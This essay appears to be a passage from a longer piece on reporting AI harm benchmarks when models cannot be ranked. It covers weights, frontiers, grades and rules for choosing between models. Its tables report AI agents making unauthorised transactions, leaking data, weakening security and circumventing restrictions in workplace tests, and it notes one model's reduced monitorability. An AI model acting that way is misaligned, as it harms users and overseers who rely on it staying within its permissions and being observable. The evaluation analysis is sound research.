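Suppose that after 100 prompts, X's average danger rating is 1 point lower than Y's and its average rating for demeaning content is 0.2 higher, each with a margin of error of 0.4. X is clearly less dangerous, but either model could be more demeaning. With 1,600 prompts, the margins shrink to 0.1. If X's rating for demeaning content is then 0.2 lower than Y's, X is less harmful on both dimensions. If it is still 0.2 higher, X is less dangerous but more demeaning, and the evaluator cannot rank the models by dominance, however many prompts are added. Admissible weights could still rank them. X's advantage in danger outweighs its disadvantage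 in demeaning content whenever danger has a weight above one sixth, so X is less harmful throughout the range from 0.4 to 0.7.

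## How should a benchmark report unranked pairs, and how can one still choose?

A reader needs both models' ratings on each dimension to check whether X is less harmful than Y at every weight from 0.4 to 0.7. An overall score does not include those ratings, so the reader can check this only if the developer or benchmark also publishes them.

### What current reports let readers compare

Developers usually publish their test results in a system card, a document on a new model's behaviour and risks. Recent cards report harm and honesty through many separate tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 has one chapter on harmlessness and another on honesty, with tests on factual questions and false premises. Its card for Claude Opus 5 reports harmless responses to harmful requests separately from refusals of benign ones, so readers can see whether a model looks safe only because it refuses a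 lot.

The summaries in these cards omit some detail. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as generally similar to its earlier models, but also reports that they did worse in conversations about suicide and self-harm. A reader who remembers only "similar" might think the old and new models were tied. Anthropic largely fixed the problem by changing the instructions that claude.ai gives the model, so developers who use the model without those instructions may not get the fix.

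For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI gives enough detail for a reader to work out a partial order. It tested Astra and three GPT-5.6 models in realistic workplace software, such as email and project management, and counted unintended outcomes. It ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user for approval. The category rows below are all with the policy:

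| Outcome | Luna | Terra | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, without policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Overall, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 8.5% | 4.6% | 8.8% | 4.5% |
| Destructive actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Disrupted services | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Weakened security | 2.1% | 0.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
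| Unauthorised messages | 7.3% | 6.6% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Astra has the lowest or joint lowest rate in every category, so it ranks as least harmful whatever positive weights a reader gives the categories. Dominance ranks none of the other three pairs. Terra is worse than Luna and Sol only at circumventing restrictions, and Luna is worse than Sol only at weakening security. The overall rates still put all four models in order, but Sol's overall rate is lower than Luna's without the policy and higher with it.

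AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, turns results into grades. It tests chatbots on 12 kinds of hazard, including hate and specialised advice on health, and counts the responses that violate its standard:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Fewer than 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many as the reference system |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
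| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Poor | More than 3 times as many |

The reference combines the two open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters that did best on the benchmark. According to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), MLCommons wanted grades a non-expert could understand, and the grades are relative rather than an absolute measure of safety. If MLCommons changed the reference, a system's grade could change even though its responses had not.

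Two systems with the same grade can have different violation rates. If the reference violates the standard in 2% of its responses, "Good" covers everything from 1% to 3%, so one "Good" system could have three times as many violations as another. MLCommons also grades each hazard separately, so a system with a higher grade on every hazard must have a lower violation rate on each. But if two systems share a grade on one hazard, the system with better grades on the others may be worse on that one.

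### Keeping rare disasters out of the average

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, score AI agents on four dimensions:

- **Consistency:** whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** whether it copes with faults and rephrased instructions.
- **Predictability:** whether its stated confidence matches its results.
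- **Safety:** how often it breaks a rule and how severe the consequences are.

Their overall score is a plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They report safety separately and treat any decline in it as violating a hard constraint, because an average would hide rare but severe failures.

For example, suppose two agents each score 0.80 on the first three dimensions. One never breaks a rule, and the other does something catastrophic in 1% of tasks. Their safety scores are 1 and 0.99, so averaging all four dimensions would give them 0.85 and 0.8475, a difference few buyers would notice.

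The safety score has a milder version of this problem. It is 1 minus the product of the violation rate and the average severity, where a low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does an agent with low-severity violations in 4%. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the violation rate and the severity separately, and neither agent dominates the other on those two measures.

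The equal weights in their overall score are only a default. They suggest that someone using an agent for creative work could leave out the part of consistency that rewards taking the same steps every time. They also tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, although the newest models broke far fewer rules. They list their use of an AI judge to decide what counted as a violation as a limitation.

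### A design for reporting

A benchmark could show both its rankings and its gaps by following five steps:

1. Publish each model's ratings on every dimension, with margins of error.
2. State the admissible weights, and the reasons for them, before running the tests.
3. Report the share of output pairs that remain unranked, and the likely causes.
4. Show which rankings of models hold at every admissible weight.
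5. Label any single score with its weights, and show how it changes at other admissible weights.

For example, suppose evaluators applying this to OpenAI's workplace results agree that no category should count more than ten times as much as another. With the confirmation policy, this limit is enough to rank all four models, from least to most harmful: Astra, Terra, Luna, Sol. Sol would rank as less harmful than Luna only if weakened security counted more than about 20 times as much as each of the other categories.

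Without the policy, Luna and Sol remain unranked. Sol has fewer data leaks (14.1% against 15.4%) and fewer unauthorised messages (12.9% against 15.6%), but Luna has fewer unauthorised transactions (33.5% against 38.0%) and does slightly better in three other categories. Sol ranks as less harmful if leaks and messages each count more than 1.5 times as much as each other category. Sol also has the lower overall rate, but Luna has the lower plain average across the seven categories (10.7% against 11.0%). The overall rate presumably gives more weight to outcomes that more of the tasks could produce, but the number of tasks that could produce an outcome doesn't show how bad it is. OpenAI prints no margins of error beside these rates, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

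The share of unranked pairs depends on which outputs are compared, so shares are comparable only if they come from the same set of outputs. With weights on danger from 0.4 to 0.7, two of the six pairs of painkiller answers are unranked, or 33%. Without answer C, two of the remaining three pairs are unranked, or 67%. Adding many terrible outputs that lose to everything else could therefore make a benchmark's share look small.

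Reporting why pairs are unranked is at least as useful as reporting what share are. If judges have the answer options proposed earlier, a report on 500 pairs might list 90 as unranked: 50 because of conflicting harms, 25 because of missing facts, and 15 because confident judges disagreed. A pharmacologist could help with the missing facts and a clearer policy might settle the disagreements, but neither would necessarily help with the conflicting harms.

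OpenAI comes close to the last step on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. It reports the adjusted score, the raw score and the average length together. GPT-5.6 Terra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 58.7 to 55.6 on raw scores, but both score 57.0 after the adjustment because Sol's answers are about 520 characters shorter. A reader who thinks brevity matters less can see that Terra leads under a smaller penalty.

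### Comparing results from the same context

These methods require evaluators to test the models under the same conditions. Someone who compared Sol with the confirmation policy (8.0%) to Terra without it (13.5%) would conclude that Sol is safer, although Terra has the lower overall rate in each condition. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because policies, graders and datasets change.

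Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn this kind of warning into a rule. They built a system for choosing models for particular jobs at the software company EPAM, such as moving a database to new software. Two values v₁ and v₂ are comparable (written v₁ ~ v₂) under this condition:

v₁ ~ v₂ if and only if σ₁ = σ₂, κ₁ = κ₂ and d₁ = d₂

Here σ is the attribute, such as the rate of data leaks, and d is the dataset. The evaluation context, κ, includes the version of the evaluator, the scoring rules and every setting that has to stay fixed. Evaluators declare in advance what they will vary. If they are comparing models, the confirmation policy is part of κ and must be the same for every model, but if they are testing the policy, they vary it and keep the model fixed.

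The rule sorts results into classes, and a ranking or a frontier makes sense only within one class. Context can matter as much as the choice of model. In one of their tests, the same configuration change raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in another, and made no difference in a third. A looser version of the rule applies to AILuminate. MLCommons says companies that quote an overall grade must also name the system, language, benchmark version and retrieval date.

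Grynets and colleagues add that a missing result should not be counted as zero. On a harm scale, a zero would give a perfect score for demeaning content to a model nobody had tested for it. They include a model in the frontier only once it has comparable results for every objective. They also check that an agent that does nothing useful cannot win. MASK's honesty score would fail that check because it gives full credit for evasion.

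A measurement can be unreliable even when the context is matched. One of the AI judges tested changed its verdict on 16.2% of repeated items, even at a temperature of 0.

### Why optimising systems miss hard choices

Even with an excellent report, a buyer may find two models on the frontier and have to pick one. AI agents that make decisions for people face similar choices, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that current designs cannot recognise them.

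A system that minimises a weighted harm score always finds a winner or a tie, so no choice looks hard. A system that computes a frontier would keep both A+ and B, but keeping two options does not show that the choice between them is hard. It would also keep two options that were exactly equal because their advantages balanced out. It could even keep a pair as lopsided as preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, since each is better in some respect.

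The paper sees three consequences:

- Developers cannot align such a system with values that have no exact exchange rate.
- People may distrust a decision-maker that never finds a choice difficult.
- A system that learns from people's choices will mistake arbitrary picks for preferences.

The distrust argument seems the weakest. The paper itself concedes that people have long relied on ordinary software that cannot recognise hard choices either.

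The paper's proposed remedy works like admissible weights, in that the system has several sets of weights and prefers an option only when every set favours it. With weights on danger of 0.4 and 0.7, it would flag B as a hard choice against both A and A+. The paper contrasts this with robust optimisation, an engineering method for handling uncertain weights, partly because that method uses a continuous range. But a range and its two ends give the same rankings when the comparison is between weighted sums of two dimensions. The real difference is in interpretation and doesn't affect the system's output, since robust optimisation assumes that a correct weight exists and the proposal does not.

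Recognising a hard choice does not resolve it. People can sometimes resolve one by thinking about what they care about until they come to prefer one option. The paper argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its own objectives in a similar way, and that letting it do so could be dangerous. The alternatives are to hand the choice to a person or to pick at random.

These arguments mainly concern systems such as self-driving cars. The paper questions whether a language model asked to choose between two holidays is really choosing, since the model has no stake in the trip. Its other main example is a study of policies for allocating donated livers. The researchers discarded the dominated policies, showed how the rest traded off deaths against transport distance and regional inequality, and left the choice to policymakers.

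### Rules for choosing from the frontier

*The Specification Trap* argues that a frontier only postpones the problem, because a system that has to act must still pick one option. The paper allows three ways to pick. The system can use implicit weights, which brings back the common measure that the frontier was supposed to avoid. It can choose arbitrarily, but then it can no longer claim to follow human values. Or it can ask a person every time, but this is too slow for a system that makes many decisions, and the person's choice does not prove what anyone ought to choose.

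The argument is right that a frontier does not determine which model to choose, but its objections are much weaker for a buyer than for an autonomous system. A buyer can state its weights explicitly. A pharmacy can give danger a weight of 0.65 when choosing a model for its advice line without claiming that this is the true exchange rate between danger and insult everywhere. Buyers also choose models rarely enough for a person to make the decision, and that person needs reasons that others can challenge, not a proof. The paper's main target is a specification that nobody revises, whereas a buyer can review published weights every year.

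Suppose two models typically answer like A+ and B. The common rules would choose between them like this:

| Rule | Choice between A+ and B | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standards | B if danger may not exceed 4; A+ if demeaning content may not exceed 3; neither if both limits apply | The limits are value judgements too, and may exclude everything |
| Weights for a purpose | B at weights on danger from 0.6 to 0.7; A+ from 0.4 to 0.5 | Someone can pick the weights to get the result they want |
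| An accountable person | Either, with published reasons | Slow, and another person might choose differently |
| Random choice | Each with a 50% chance | Gives nobody a reason for the result |

Buyers should apply minimum standards before computing the frontier, as Grynets and colleagues do. Suppose one of two models is less harmful than the other in every respect but does not work in the buyer's language. Computing the frontier first would eliminate the more harmful model, and the language requirement would then eliminate the other. Applying the language requirement first keeps a usable model. With this order, the frontier is empty only if no model meets the standards, which is a good reason not to buy yet.

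The purpose can change both the standards and the weights. Rabanser and colleagues note that a 90% success rate with unpredictable failures may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks, but not for an agent that acts alone. They suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves its trial stage.

A system cannot always leave the choice to a person. For example, a car cannot wait for its driver to weigh two risks in traffic. But a system can ask at selected moments, as the confirmation policy in OpenAI's tests requires for risky actions. Sol's overall rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% when the policy was in place. Those tests were about permission rather than pairs that nobody can rank, so they are only indirect evidence that asking helps with hard choices.

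Choosing at random takes little effort and can be fair. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* argues that it suits a choice between Lisbon and Barcelona but not one like that faced by Sartre's student, between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. The paper also argues that randomising partly releases an agent from accountability, because it cuts the link between the agent's internal states and the choice. This argument is less convincing for a buyer, who is still responsible for the shortlist and for deciding to draw lots.

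For most purchases, it makes sense to start with minimum standards, apply weights for the stated purpose, and let a named person choose among the remaining options. Drawing lots is reasonable when little is at stake.

### Can a developer hide a bad result behind "incomparable"?

A developer whose new model is clearly more dangerous than a rival could try to avoid losing the comparison by calling the two models incomparable, which would look less bad. To justify this, it could add dimensions until its model wins on one of them, or claim such a wide range of admissible weights that hardly any pairs can be ranked.

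Publishing the ratings by dimension makes this harder, because readers can still see the danger rating. It also helps to publish the weight at which each ranking would reverse. With the confirmation policy, dominance doesn't rank Luna and Sol, but Sol wins only if weakened security counts at least about 20 times as much as anything else. Without that figure, readers might think the two are evenly matched.

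Minimum standards also limit the excuse, since they apply to each model separately and can rule out two models without ranking them.

If evaluators fix the dimensions and weights in advance, developers cannot choose them to fit the results. Grynets and colleagues freeze each test plan and store a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone edits the plan. A developer could still run the tests privately before freezing the plan, but an outside body that runs its own tests reduces that risk.

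The opposite trick is to leave out dimensions so that one model appears to dominate. OpenAI claims a Pareto improvement for GPT-6 Astra, but the claim covers only two dimensions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's monitorability has decreased, meaning its written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour. If monitorability counted as a dimension, Astra would not dominate GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI was open about the decline, but a reader who saw only the phrase "Pareto improvement" would miss it.

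### How a series of choices can end badly

A more serious objection is that someone can make several acceptable choices and end up with an option worse than one they gave up. Suppose a developer's current model answers like A+. A cheaper version answers like B, which is unranked against A+, so the developer switches. The next version is cheaper still and answers like A, which is unranked against B, so the developer switches again. Neither switch was to a more harmful model, but the developer has gone from A+ to A, which is more dangerous and no less demeaning.

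An advantage of single scores is that a developer who used one fixed weight and refused to accept more harm could not make both switches. Moving from A+ to B requires a weight on danger of at least 4/7, while moving from B to A requires one of at most 0.5.

But a developer can avoid the loss without ranking every pair, for example by never switching to a model that is more harmful than one already given up. The developer could move from A+ to B, but not then on to A. To follow this rule, the developer has to keep records of earlier versions and, under the same-context rule, retest them whenever the tests change.

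Someone might object that A+ should not affect the decision once it is unavailable. Two developers with the same present options, B and A, could face different rules only because their histories differ. That is a little odd, but it does no harm, because neither option is more harmful than the other and both developers can acceptably keep B.

A simpler rule, which needs no records, is to switch only to a model that is less harmful at every admissible weight. Suppose a developer keeps model P and turns down Q because Q is not less harmful than P. Later the developer switches to R, which is less harmful than P. Q cannot be less harmful than R, because by transitivity Q would then also be less harmful than P. The developer therefore never ends up with a model more harmful than one they turned down. The drawback is that a developer who starts with A+ would never switch to B, however much cheaper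 B was.

Choosing at random does not by itself provide this protection. A developer who tossed a coin for each unranked pair would end up with A in one case out of four.

Changing the weights can cause the same loss. Suppose the developer moves from A+ to B at a weight of 0.6, then lowers the weight to 0.45 after new evidence about the effects of demeaning answers. A now scores 3.25 and B scores 3.65, so A looks like an improvement over B. But A+ scores 2.8, so the developer should return to A+ if it is still available.
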